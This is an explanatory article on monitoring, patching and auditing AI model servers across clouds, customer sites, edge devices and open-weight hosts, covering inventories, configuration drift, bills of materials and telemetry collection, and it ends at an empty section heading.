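# Monitoring, patching and auditing AI model servers across clouds, edge devices and customer sites

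## Where AI models are served and who controls the machines

A model server is a computer, with its software, that holds a trained AI model and answers requests from people and programs. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the question (the prompt) goes to a model server, which generates an answer and sends it back. Some model servers are in cloud companies' data centres, and others are in the buildings of the organisations that use them, such as banks and ministries. A small model can fit on a laptop.

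Monitoring means finding out what each server is doing, patching means replacing faulty or insecure software on it, and auditing means producing evidence about both that an outsider can check. The developer, meaning the company that trained the model and answers for its behaviour, often does not control every machine the model runs on. If it did, all three tasks would be fairly ordinary computer administration. The operator, meaning whoever controls the machine, may instead be a cloud company, a hosting company or a customer, and can alter what the machine reports about itself.

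### The layers of a model server

The bottom layer is the hardware and its firmware, the small programs stored on components to start and regulate them. Most large models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once, though the Claude models also run on chips from Google and Amazon, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). A hardware fault may crash the program, which an operator notices at once. Silent data corruption is worse. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines it as incorrect results without any indication from the hardware.

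The effect of such corruption on a model's answers is hard to predict. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) reports an experiment on 43 medical exam questions that OpenBioLLM, a medical model with 8 billion parameters, had answered correctly. The researchers flipped single bits in one of the running totals that the GPU keeps while it calculates, and ran the questions again. Flips in the 24 low-order bits had no effect. Flips in the top eight bits changed the text of the answer in 84.9% of 86 trials but changed the chosen option in only 5.8%, so checking only the final letter would have missed most of the damage. The researchers caused these errors deliberately, so the experiment does not measure how often chips in service make them.

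The layer above the hardware contains the operating system, usually a version of Linux, and the driver, which lets other software use the GPU. Problems in either mostly show up as crashes, slowness or security holes. The next layer is the container, a package that holds a program and the exact versions of the software libraries it needs, so that it runs the same way on different machines. A new driver or a rebuilt container can still change the model's answers slightly. Computers round after each addition, so a library that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different total, which may change the word the model picks when two are nearly tied.

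The inference engine is the program inside the container that loads the model and produces output; vLLM and SGLang are two widely used free ones. It calculates a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in the text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It also processes requests from different users in batches for speed, so a bug can depend on what else the server is doing. In August 2025 Anthropic, Claude's developer, changed the code that picks tokens, which exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The server sometimes dropped the most probable token, but only with certain batch sizes and configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

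The engine loads the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. If a server loads an old or altered set, it keeps running and producing fluent text, but the text comes from a different model. Operators often shrink the weights by quantization, which stores weights or intermediate values with fewer bits. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. But four bits can express only 16 values, and if those are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.30 becomes 0.33. Most of these errors matter little individually, but together they can change an answer. An operator who is short of memory has a motive to quantize further than the developer tested.

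Settings control how the engine uses the model, including how often it picks a less probable token, how long a text it accepts, and which standing instructions it puts before every conversation. A wrong setting can affect every request a server handles. On 25 August 2025, Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to its servers with Google chips, and some people who asked a question in English got a reply with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle.

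Safety filters are separate checks, often smaller models, that examine prompts and answers and block some of them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets customers configure such safeguards themselves on Bedrock, its service for renting out models. Turning a filter off does not change ordinary answers, so a test of answer quality would miss it unless the test included a request that the filter should block.

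The request router decides which server gets each request, and it may run on a different machine from the model. Sambi (2026), in *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, describes a gateway for customers' premises that also chooses which model to use, based on cost, speed and accuracy. A routing error can make answers worse even when every server works as designed. In August 2025, Anthropic's router sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. The error affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour.

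The order of the layers matters for trust as well as repair, because whoever controls a lower layer can usually change what the layers above it do and report. The owner of a machine can replace its operating system, and whoever runs the operating system can swap the weights file or rewrite the program that prints the version number. Whether a model server can be trusted therefore depends heavily on where the machine is and who controls it.

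### Six places of deployment

A developer has the most control over servers it operates itself, such as those behind Anthropic's own API, the interface through which other programs send requests to Claude. A developer can operate servers without owning the building they are in. For example, customers buy Claude Platform on AWS through Amazon's cloud, but Anthropic lists itself as the operator of the stack.

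Bedrock is the clearest example of the partner cloud, where the cloud company is the operator. In each region (a group of data centres in one area), AWS keeps one deployment account per developer and copies the developer's inference software into it. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers have no access to these accounts, so they cannot see the logs, prompts or answers. AWS may have more access. According to AWS's *Data retention*, a customer who wants Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 must agree that AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and may have people review them. This condition comes from the developer, and most models on Bedrock do not have it.

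Connected customer sites, where the server stands on the customer's premises but keeps a link to the outside, are newer for models of this class. In April 2025, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offered its latest models in this form (TechTarget, *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*). In December 2026, AWS announced both companies' models through a service called AI Factories; Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) covers the OpenAI side. The customer provides floor space, power and cooling, and AWS installs and runs the chips, network and storage (Cornelißen, *Claude on-premises*, 2026). The installation stays connected to an AWS region. HeadTopics' *AWSがAnthropicやOpenAIのAIモデルをオンプレミスで提供開始* (2026) reports that prompts, answers and automatic safety checks remain in the building, while management and software updates pass through that region.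 This detail is important, but the source is weak because it is a short repost of another outlet's article. Demand is still partly prospective. Infobae's *AWS permitirá ejecutar Claude dentro de los centros de datos* (2026) names interested organisations including the Turkish bank Akbank, which sees a way to meet local data rules, and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras, which is only exploring the idea.

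At sites connected to Google Cloud, by contrast, the customer buys and maintains the hardware and Google manages the software, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*. The model shuts down if the link to Google Cloud fails for more than 30 minutes.

A disconnected site has no link to outside networks. Google offers its Gemini models there too, on hardware that it supplies. Someone downloads the software on a machine with internet access, copies it to a portable drive, carries the drive in and compares checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change if the file changes. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists what this requires. A matching checksum shows that the software arrived intact, but it is not evidence of what the machine runs a month later. The operator is not always the customer, since the hosting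 company Cirrascale offers to run Gemini for others in both connected and disconnected form.

Edge devices are machines near the user, such as phones, vehicles and shop computers, and they usually run smaller models. TechTarget reported that Docker, which makes container software, lets programmers run Google's free Gemma model on their own computers. Google also makes a larger device for field and remote sites, a portable appliance of about 100 pounds that contains a private cloud of three servers. According to Google Cloud, it can run containers outside any data centre. A model's developer may rarely or never receive data from devices like these.

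When a developer publishes open weights, which anyone can download, others can serve the model without the developer's involvement. Together AI, for instance, is an independent company that sells access to open models from developers such as DeepSeek and Meta. Many ordinary companies host open models for their own use, as do private individuals. Some of these individuals run the models with a free program called Ollama and leave their servers open to the internet.

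### Who can do what

In the table below, telemetry means the measurements and logs that a server sends to a central system. The entries for partner clouds and connected sites are based largely on what AWS and Google promise. Most of the entries for disconnected sites, edge devices and independent hosts follow from who physically possesses the machine.

| Place | Read prompts | Read telemetry | Install an update | Stop the server | Copy the weights |
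|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Developer, within its privacy rules | Developer | Developer | Developer; also the cloud company, if it owns the machines | Developer |
| Partner cloud | Customer; for some models the cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company, after the developer delivers a new version | Cloud company | Cloud company and developer |
| Connected customer site | Customer | Cloud company, perhaps with gaps | Cloud company | Customer or cloud company | Nobody on site, if the hardware protection holds |
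| Disconnected site | Customer or its contractor | Customer or its contractor | Customer or its contractor, from files the supplier provides | Customer or its contractor | Customer or its contractor, unless encryption prevents it |
| Edge device | Owner; the app's maker, if the app uploads them | Owner; the app's maker, if the app uploads it | Maker of the app or device, when it is online | Owner | An owner with enough skill |
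| Independent host of open weights | Host | Host | Host | Host | Anyone |

The connected site differs from the other rows because whoever controls the building cannot, in principle, take the model weights stored there. Google relies on confidential virtual machines, whose memory the hardware encrypts so that the operator cannot read it. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* describes them as protection for both weights and prompts. AWS uses its own hardware system, Nitro v7, which it claims provides "zero operator access". Infobae, relaying TechCrunch, reports that Nitro v7 was one of the reasons Anthropic agreed to let Claude run outside its usual environment. These security claims come from the vendors themselves, and the "nobody" in the last column is correct only if the hardware works as they describe.

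AWS's promises about who can see customer data also seem to conflict in one case. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, reports that customers in some regions can run Claude Fable in an AI Factory and that neither AWS nor Anthropic can see their data there. On ordinary Bedrock, however, customers who use the current Fable models must accept that AWS staff may review their prompts. Both can be true only if AI Factories have a different rule, perhaps one in which automatic checks inside the building replace human reviewers. A customer with strict confidentiality duties would want that rule in writing.

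Telemetry is weaker than it looks in the table. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API release notes* (2025) listed a known issue in the service's September 2025 preview: the monitoring system failed to capture a group of measurements. So even a company that manages the software may have incomplete data about a machine in someone else's building.

### Three questions about any server

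People easily confuse three questions about a server: whether it is healthy, whether it is running what it should, and whether someone who distrusts its operator can know what it is running. Answering one of them well does not answer the others.

A server is healthy if it responds, does so quickly enough, and gives answers as good as the model's normally are. A server with a chip that flips bits is unhealthy even if every file on it is approved. An operator checks a server's identity, meaning whether it is running what it should, by comparing its firmware, software, weights, settings and filters with a list of what the developer approved. A healthy server can fail this comparison. For example, a server whose operator has swapped in more heavily quantized weights to save memory would fail, though it may well respond faster than before.

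An honest and competent operator can answer both questions, but others may not be able to rely on the answers, because the evidence comes from a machine that the operator controls. A dashboard showing the right version number on every server is only about as trustworthy as the operator. A bank may doubt that the cloud company leaves its prompts alone, the model's developer may doubt that the bank leaves the weights alone, and a regulator may have reason to doubt all of them. Each needs evidence that the operator could not have forged, which takes far more work to produce than a health check.

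### An invented fleet

Suppose a developer is responsible for 1,000 model servers: 700 in ten cloud regions, 240 at 60 connected customer sites and 60 at 15 disconnected sites. In addition, 20,000 edge devices run a small model. These figures exclude copies of open weights on other companies' machines.

If the servers are spread evenly, each region has 70 and each customer site has four. Customer sites hold 30% of the servers but make up 75 of the 85 locations, so most of the work that has to be done separately for each location, such as agreeing on a time for updates or sending a technician, is at customer sites. Updating the disconnected sites, which hold 6% of the servers, takes 15 separate deliveries by hand. If one in a hundred edge devices is switched off on a given day, 200 of them miss that day's update.

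In a fleet this size, the location of faulty servers affects whether the developer can detect them. Suppose every server gets an equal share of requests and 0.8% of answers are bad, the level at which Anthropic's routing error began. Eight servers giving only bad answers would produce that figure. If all eight were in one cloud region, they would make up more than a tenth of its machines, and the region's measurements might reveal the fault. If they were the eight machines at two disconnected sites, the developer's central system would not show it.

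## Keeping an inventory of servers, model copies and versions

When someone discloses a flaw in an inference engine, the developer needs a list of its servers and the versions they run to find the ones affected. Audits depend on the same list. Suppose the developer of the invented fleet reports that it has fixed 980 of its 1,000 model servers, or 98%. If another 50 unfixed machines run the model but are missing from the list, the true figure is 93%, and 70 servers still have the flaw instead of 20. Unlisted machines are especially likely to miss a fix because the update system usually takes its addresses from the list. An auditor who checks a random sample from the list will not find them either.

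In December 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, published draft guidance that covers AI inventories. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* quotes a passage on listing "AI models, APIs, keys, agents, data" and their connections and permissions. The draft drew more than 1,400 comments, and NIST (2026) was still developing it in May 2026.

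### What a record contains

A usable record lists the server's owner, its location, and the name and telephone number of the person responsible for it. A named person is needed because at a customer site the owner, the operator and the developer can each assume that another of them is looking after the machine. The record also lists the hardware, firmware, engine version, settings and safety filter version.

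A cryptographic hash identifies a model's weights. It is a checksum that nobody can feasibly reproduce with a different file, and it is more reliable than a version name because one name can cover several files. The same model has one hash when stored at 16 bits per weight and another at 4 bits, so the developer needs to record a hash for each format it has approved. If an operator quantizes the weights further, the new file's hash will not match any on record.

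The final field records when the server last made contact. Without it, a server that matches its record today looks the same as one that matched in June and has sent nothing since.

The developer cannot always fill in these fields itself. On Bedrock, for example, AWS keeps developers out of the accounts where their models run, so a developer has to ask AWS what is there and may get a total for each region rather than a record for each machine.

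### Comparing the record with the machine

When the developer approves a release, it should record what each server is supposed to run, before anyone installs the release. If it compiled this list from what servers were already running, every existing mistake would become part of the standard.

The next step is to observe what the servers are running. A small program on each server can read the versions, compute the hash and send in the results. The developer also needs independent sources, such as cloud bills, purchase records for GPUs and scans of its own network, to find machines without this program. At a disconnected site, someone has to export the results to a file and carry it out. If that happens every three months, the information is on average about six weeks old.

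The comparison has to find both servers that are on the list but do not respond, perhaps because they have failed or someone has moved them, and servers that are running but are not on the list. For servers that are both listed and observed, software compares each field in the record with the observed value.

Someone then has to resolve each difference by changing the server or correcting the record. If an engineer had permission to change a limit in an emergency but forgot to write it down, the record needs correcting. If the weights have an unknown hash, the operator should copy the disk before restoring the approved file, since restoring it could destroy evidence of who replaced it. Differences that stay open need a named person responsible and a deadline, or the report fills up with familiar exceptions and people stop reading it.

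All of this assumes an honest operator, since ruling out a false report takes signed evidence from the hardware.

### Configuration drift

Configuration drift occurs when a server's settings gradually diverge from the approved ones, usually through small changes that seemed reasonable at the time. The invented record below is for one of four servers at a bank, a connected customer site.

| Field | Should be | Observed on 6 October |
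|---|---|---|
| Owner | The bank | The bank |
| Place | Site 17, room 2, rack 4 | Site 17, room 2, rack 4 |
| Hardware | Eight GPUs, serial numbers on file | Eight GPUs, serial numbers match |
| Firmware | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Engine version | 4.2, the current release | 4.2 |
| Hash of the weights | 9f3a…c21e | 9f3a…c21e |
| Settings | Accept requests at 127.0.0.1 | **Accept requests at 0.0.0.0** |
| Safety-filter version | 12 | 12 |
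| Last contact | Within 24 hours | 04:10 the same day |
| Person responsible | The bank's named administrator | The same person |

A computer uses the address 127.0.0.1 to reach itself. With this approved setting, the engine accepts requests only from a gateway program on the same server. The gateway checks passwords, applies the safety filter and keeps a log. If the setting is 0.0.0.0, the engine accepts requests from any machine that can reach the server over the network. Perhaps a technician changed the setting to test from a laptop and forgot to change it back.

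Anyone on the bank's network can now send prompts straight to the engine, with no password, filter or log. A dashboard of version numbers would show nothing wrong, because the engine is current and the weights are correct. The safety-filter field also matches, since the filter is still running, although these requests bypass it. A test of answer quality would probably miss the problem too.

The administrator restores the setting and restarts the engine. Many programs read their settings only when they start, so without a restart the engine could keep using the old value even though the file on disk is correct. For the same reason, the observation should come from the running program where possible. The administrator then checks the network's logs for direct requests made since the last matching observation, and checks the other three servers. If the technician regularly needs to test from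 a laptop, the bank should provide an approved way to do it, or the setting will probably drift again.

### Bills of materials

An inventory entry such as "engine 4.2" doesn't list the libraries inside that version, any of which may have a flaw. Those libraries belong in a software bill of materials, which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) defines as a nested inventory, in which software is made up of components that have their own components. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this guidance with 17 partner bodies from around the world.

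If someone finds a flaw in a library that reads images, the developer can search its software bills of materials to find which engine versions contain the library, say 4.1 and 4.2, and then search its server records for machines running either version. The developer needs one bill for each build of the software, and CISA recommends creating a new one with every build, so three bills are enough for 1,000 servers running three builds.

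This search is useful only if the bills are complete. CISA wants someone who does not find a component in the bill to be able to conclude that a flaw in that component does not affect them. The bill therefore has to include libraries that other libraries bring in, and where information is missing, its author should state whether it is unknown or withheld. A digital signature lets the recipient check who wrote the bill and that nobody has altered it since, but the author may still have left something out. Tools that analyse the finished program can find some omissions.

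A bill of materials would probably have missed the bank's problem. CISA allows authors to include configuration files but does not ask them to, and a bill that describes a build does not record what a technician changed afterwards. Cloud services can also change their software so often that a new bill for every change would overwhelm both sender and recipient. CISA suggests that an API could supply snapshots instead.

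The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published a list of additional bill-of-materials entries for AI systems. They include the model's name and version, a hash of the weights, the training datasets, the firmware and runtime software, and any filters on inputs and outputs. These entries cover most of the technical fields in the bank's record, but not the location, the last contact or the person responsible, because a bill of materials describes a product and the same product may run on hundreds of machines. The list is voluntary, and the group considers a bill of materials insufficient unless organisations connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners.

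### Copies that escape the list

A list of servers can miss copies of the model stored elsewhere. If each of the invented fleet's 1,000 servers holds one copy of the weights, each of its 85 locations keeps one backup, and engineers have copied the weights to 15 test machines, there are 1,100 copies.

Test machines get left out of the inventory because an engineer sets one up in an afternoon to reproduce a bug, and nobody regards it as part of the service. It may have real weights and no safety filter. Backups get left out because the backup system copies whatever is on the disk, and the people who run it may not know that the disk holds a model. Restoring a year-old backup also restores year-old software, with every flaw the developer has fixed since. Teams lose track of a retired service's copies when they delete its record on the day it closes and plan to wipe the disks later. Keeping the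 record until someone confirms the wipe prevents this.

Inference engines inside other products are harder to find. A company might buy a program that summarises customer calls without knowing that it contains vLLM and a small model. Searching the company's records for vLLM servers would then miss the machine, because it is listed under the product's name. The product's bill of materials should list the engine if the maker prepared the document properly. CISA recommends listing even code copied and pasted from another project as a dependency, so that people who learn of a flaw in the original can find the copy.

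The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI covers copies of model weights in its safety and security chapter, which applies only to developers of the most advanced models. The chapter, published as the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), includes measures for "a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where model parameters are stored" (parameters here means weights) and for an alert when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

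The registry measure applies to "unreleased" weights, a term the chapter's glossary does not define. It probably means weights that the developer has not published, because the chapter's security commitment lasts until the weights are publicly available for download or securely deleted. The registry would then include backups, test machines and copies in other companies' buildings, though the developer may have to rely on those companies to report them. If the term covered only models that are not yet on the market, the registry would leave out almost every server in a commercial fleet.

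The security commitment does not apply to a model if anyone can download a more capable one. A signatory may also replace the registry with another measure that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the choice in its report to the EU's AI Office. The registry is narrower than a full inventory because it gives the location of the weights but not the engine, settings or filter used with them.

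### Servers that only a scan can find

Once a developer publishes weights, it can't practically list the machines that run them. An outsider can still look for servers that answer requests from the internet. For SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, researchers at the security company SentinelOne worked with the internet-scanning company Censys to look for exposed copies of Ollama, the free program for running open models. Ollama normally listens at 127.0.0.1 and becomes exposed through the same change that appears in the bank's record.

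Over 293 days, the researchers made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (machines visible on the internet) in 130 countries. China had about 30% of the hosts and the United States just over 20%, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*. Most hosts were visible only briefly. The 13% that appeared more than 100 times, about 23,000 machines, produced nearly 76% of the observations, or roughly 240 each. Another 36% appeared once.

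The total of 175,108 was built up over most of a year, so it is not the number of servers exposed on any one day. It may also count some machines more than once if their internet addresses changed. In *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, the independent researcher insecurestack (2026) counted about 25,000 in April 2026 using Shodan, a search engine for devices on the internet. A snapshot should be much lower than the cumulative total, but neither count can be used to check the other because the dates and scanners were different.

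Finding a host does not reveal who is responsible for it. Depending on the method, 16% or 19% of the classifications were empty, so the researchers could not tell whether those hosts were on, say, a cloud company's network or a home internet provider's. Even when the network is known, there may be nobody who can shut the host down. A cloud company can switch off a customer's machine, but often nobody has comparable control over a computer in someone's home. Over 48% of hosts also advertised support for tool calling, which lets a model run code or operate other software.

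Scanning misses servers behind firewalls, servers on private networks, disconnected sites and any machine that is switched off when the scanner tries it. This study also looked only for Ollama, so it does not count servers that run vLLM or SGLang. Its results cannot be used to estimate how many private Ollama servers exist or how well their owners run them. Ollama is private by default, so the people who exposed it had changed a setting or used a configuration in which someone else had, and they may differ from other users. A company that finds none of its addresses in such a scan learns that its servers were not visible from outside, but learns nothing about their weights or versions.

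SentinelLABS concludes more broadly from the study that responsibility is spread across thousands of home users and small operators, who all depend on a few model makers. It calls this a governance inversion. The evidence for the dependence is fairly strong within this group. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families, in that order, whether the researchers counted observations, hosts or days on which a host appeared. The same 4-bit format was on 48% of hosts. A flaw in how that format handles certain text could affect many of these machines at once, and the companies that released the models would have no way to update them.

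SentinelLABS credits published weights with making research and flexible deployment possible, and does not conclude that developers should stop publishing them. It argues for monitoring after release and better ways to disclose flaws and coordinate a response. A developer can help by keeping an inventory of every file it has published, with the file's hash and known flaws. The developer would still not know where the copies are, but an operator could check a server's files against the inventory.

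## Collecting telemetry across clouds, customer sites and devices

A developer needs telemetry to learn that a GPU is overheating or that users are waiting half a minute for an answer, because an inventory lists only what each server should be running. The developer can collect telemetry only from operators who agree to send it, and third parties who run published weights on their own machines usually send none.

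### Signals and the faults they reveal

Most signals about speed and load come from the inference engine. vLLM's *Production Metrics* lists several dozen, including how full the engine's cache is. The cache is GPU memory that holds intermediate results for each conversation. When it fills up, the engine interrupts some requests to make room. NVIDIA advises operators to monitor the hardware too, by watching power, temperature, memory errors and whether drivers and firmware match across the fleet.

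| Signal | Fault it can reveal | Harmless cause of the same reading |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token (the wait before an answer begins) | Overloaded server or faulty router | Longer prompts |
| Time per output token (the pace after that) | Overheating or failing GPU | More users at once |
| Queue length | Stuck engine, or too few servers | A short burst of traffic |
| Error rate | Crash or wrong setting | A customer's program sending malformed requests |
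| Cache use and interrupted requests | Too little memory for the traffic | A few very long conversations |
| GPU temperature | Failed fan or blocked airflow | Heavy load |
| GPU memory errors | Failing memory chip | Occasional errors that the hardware corrects |
| Software version | Missed or reversed update | A planned test of the next version |
| Share of requests the safety filter blocks | Filter switched off or set too strictly | A change in what users ask |

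Few of these readings identify a fault on their own. If the time to first token rises while the queue is empty and prompts are not longer than usual, load is probably not the cause, and an engineer can check the hardware or the router.

Operators need to count errors at the request router as well as on the server, because a crashed server cannot report the requests it dropped. Red Hat's *Distributed Inference with llm-d observability* describes such counts for llm-d, software that spreads requests over several vLLM servers. Red Hat labels the feature a Developer Preview and advises against using it in production.

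vLLM also counts corrupted requests, in which the engine's calculation produced something that is not a number at all. A flipped bit often produces a valid but wrong number instead, and this counter does not register those.

vLLM's list has no signal for safety filters, so the developer has to add one. It is most useful next to the engine's own count. Take the bank whose engine had started to accept requests from the whole network. If the engine processed 10,000 prompts in a day and the filter checked 9,700, then 300 prompts went around the filter.

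### Names that are still changing

Different engines can report the same signal under different names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records measurements, proposes common names. For example, vLLM reports the time to first token as `vllm:time_to_first_token_seconds`, while OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* calls it `gen_ai.server.time_to_first_token`.

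These conventions are not settled. OpenTelemetry gives them the status "Development", although some general fields they use, such as the server's address, are stable. In June 2026 the project moved them to their own repository, which had no official release by 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). OpenTelemetry has also asked that existing tools keep sending older names unless the user opts in to the newest, so two tools can both follow the conventions but use different names for the same data.

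Engines rename their own signals too. vLLM used to report the share of its cache in use as `gpu_cache_usage_perc` and now reports it as `kv_cache_usage_perc`. An alarm set on the old name gets no data from upgraded servers, so it never goes off for them. Under vLLM's policy, the version after a deprecation hides the old measurement but lets operators turn it back on, and the version after that removes it. A developer with servers on several versions can convert all the names to its own standard set before storing the values.

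### The path of one measurement

Suppose someone at the bank sends a prompt and waits 1.4 seconds for the first token. The engine keeps running totals of how many requests received their first token within half a second, one second, two seconds and so on. It adds one to every total whose limit is above 1.4 seconds, and publishes the totals rather than the individual time.

A collector, a small program on the same server, reads all the totals every 15 seconds. It adds the time, the site and the server's name, and once a minute it sends a batch over an encrypted connection to the developer's central store. The store checks the collector's credentials, saves the values and compares them with its alarm rules. Elastic's *NVIDIA GPU OpenTelemetry Assets* describes a similar arrangement for GPUs, in which the collector reads NVIDIA's measurements every ten seconds, labels them and forwards them.

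Putting the collector on the same machine helps security because vLLM publishes its measurements through the same server program that accepts prompts. If the bank opened the server's port to let a central system read the measurements, other machines might be able to send prompts through it.

The central store can add up totals from many servers, but it cannot safely average their percentages. Suppose one server answers 900 requests, 9 of them slowly, and another answers 100, 50 of them slowly. The average of 1% and 50% is 25.5%, but the true share of slow requests is 59 in 1,000, or 5.9%. Even the correct figure hides the second server's serious problem, so the store should keep each server's totals separately, at least for a few weeks.

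Logs of individual requests take up far more space than totals, so operators often keep only a sample. If they keep 1% at random and a fault affects 20 requests, the sample has an 82% chance of containing none of them. Keeping every failed or slow request and sampling the rest helps operators investigate crashes and delays, but not fluent wrong answers, because the engine counts those as successes.

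### Lost connections, wrong clocks and disconnected sites

When a site loses its connection, the collector has to store measurements on disk and send them later, and its settings determine how much data reaches the central record. NVIDIA's *Configuration* gives the defaults for the company's GPU monitoring agent, which does the collector's job. The agent exports data every minute, retries a failed export up to three times and keeps 24 hours of data on the server. But each export covers only the last minute, so an hour without a connection would apparently leave a gap of about an hour in the central record, even though the missing data was still on the server's disk.

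If the link can carry measurements at twice the normal rate, a six-hour backlog takes six hours to clear, because new measurements use half the capacity. The collector should send the newest values first so that alarms work again immediately.

Clock differences can put events in the wrong order. If a server's clock is 40 seconds slow, errors that began just after a configuration change at 10:00:00 seem to have begun at 9:59:20, and an engineer may wrongly rule out the change as the cause. The central store should record when each batch arrived as well as the server's own timestamp. A server whose batches always seem to take 40 seconds longer to arrive than its neighbours' probably has a slow clock. Clock differences usually don't affect the time to first token, because one machine measures both the start and the end.

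NVIDIA's *Usage* describes an offline mode for disconnected sites, in which the agent writes measurements to files for a set period (five minutes in the example), which is enough for a spot check. For a continuous record, the site needs its own data store and dashboards, and someone there to respond to alarms, because a file sent out every three months would reveal a failed fan too late.

The customer will usually want to inspect the files before they leave the site, so plain text is better than a format only the developer can read. Numbering the files makes a missing one obvious. Whoever exports them should compare the site's clock with a reliable one and write down the difference, because a clock that gains one second a day is about 90 seconds ahead after three months.

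### How much data this produces

If each of the invented fleet's 1,000 servers produces 500 measurements every 15 seconds, the central store receives about 33,000 values a second, or 2.88 billion a day. If each value and its timestamp together take 16 bytes, that is 46 gigabytes a day before compression.

A server can easily reach 500 measurements. OpenTelemetry recommends 14 boundaries for its measurement of request duration, which divide the times into 15 ranges. A store that keeps each figure separately holds 17 values for this one signal, because it also records the number of requests and their total duration. Labels increase the volume further. If a developer splits 50 of the 500 measurements by customer and the server has 20 customers, those 50 become 1,000.

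The developer can read the values less often or have each site summarise them before sending. The table shows how these options affect the data from a queue that is normally empty but jumps to 100 requests for 20 seconds.

| Method | Values a day | What the central store shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reading every 15 seconds | 2.88 billion | One or two readings of 100 |
| Reading every 60 seconds | 720 million | Nothing, two times out of three |
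| Five-minute average of the 15-second readings | 144 million | An average of 5 or 10 |
| Five-minute minimum, average and maximum | 432 million | A maximum of 100 |

The summary with a maximum uses 15% of the full volume and still shows the jam, but not when in the five minutes it happened or how long it lasted. Even the 15-second readings could miss a five-second jam. Running totals are less likely to miss events. A burst of 200 errors appears in the total at the next reading, however late that is, unless the engine restarts first and resets the total to zero.

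A reasonable compromise for most sites is to send summaries and keep the detailed values on site for a few days, so that an engineer can fetch them after an alarm. But if the server's disk fails, the detailed values from the hours before the failure are lost.

Edge devices add little to the total. If each of the 20,000 devices sends 20 values a day, together they send 400,000, about 0.01% of what the servers send. The owner's battery, data allowance and willingness to share limit what a device can send, so an app would normally send a daily summary at most.

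### Numbers, redacted samples or full prompts

Prompts and answers reveal more about a fault than the numbers covered so far, but they also reveal more about people. For this reason, OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* has tools record the model's name and token counts by default, and full prompts and answers only if someone opts in.

If the developer collects only numbers, it can detect slowness, crashes, overheating and a filter that blocks nothing, but not wrong answers. For example, the Thai characters that appeared in some of Claude's English answers would hardly have changed the token counts. A server with the wrong weights can also look normal if it produces answers of the usual length at the usual speed. The developer can find some of these faults without any customer's data by running its own test prompts. Numbers also reveal some private information, since they show when a customer's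 staff are working and how much they use the model.

Redacted samples are real conversations from which software has removed names, account numbers and similar details. They would probably have shown the Thai characters, but they miss rare faults that fall outside the sample and faults in the removed details. If a bug gives one client's balance to another client, the redacted answer may look normal because the name and the amount are gone. Redaction software also makes mistakes, and a description of someone's job and illness can identify them without a name.

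If customers consent to sharing full prompts, an engineer can repeat the request that failed. But the customers who agree may not be typical. A ministry with confidential documents is likely to refuse, so engineers would not see a fault that occurs only with long legal texts in its language. A bank's consent also does not cover the clients named in its prompts, and the contract has to specify who may read those prompts. A central store of full prompts is also a far more attractive target for thieves than a store of temperature readings.

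For most customer sites, the best default seems to be collecting numerical metrics and running the developer's own test prompts. Engineers can then ask for particular conversations when they are investigating a fault, which needs much narrower permission than collecting conversations continuously.

### GPU monitoring software and who receives its data

NVIDIA offers a free service called Fleet Intelligence to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs. The customer installs a software agent on each server. The agent collects temperatures, power use, errors and software versions and sends them to NVIDIA's cloud, where the customer can view them on a dashboard. NVIDIA says the agent is read-only and collects only data about the machine, so it should not send prompts. The agent's code is public, so a customer can check both claims.

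Both NVIDIA and the customer receive the data. NVIDIA also gathers anonymous fault signals from all installations and plans to use them to predict failures. This could help customers, because a single bank with 32 GPUs has too few failures to learn which errors come before them. Cloud companies can set their own alerts for tenants' machines.

The company that trained the model does not automatically receive this telemetry. If the bank uses Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA and the bank may know that a GPU is failing while the developer sees only slow answers. The bank can share the data, and the agent can also send it to other systems that accept OpenTelemetry's format, according to NVIDIA (2026). Even NVIDIA sometimes has to negotiate, since its *Telemetry Requirements* leaves its cloud business and each partner cloud to agree on how telemetry is delivered.

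The software can also show where GPUs are. Honest operators would mainly use this to check their inventory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* describes it as a possible deterrent to smuggling but notes that installation is voluntary. A smuggler would presumably not install it. NVIDIA denies that its GPUs contain tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

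A developer whose model also runs on Google's or Amazon's chips needs other tools to monitor those chips. It still needs signals from the inference engine, whichever chip it uses.

### Silence, false reports and leaked secrets

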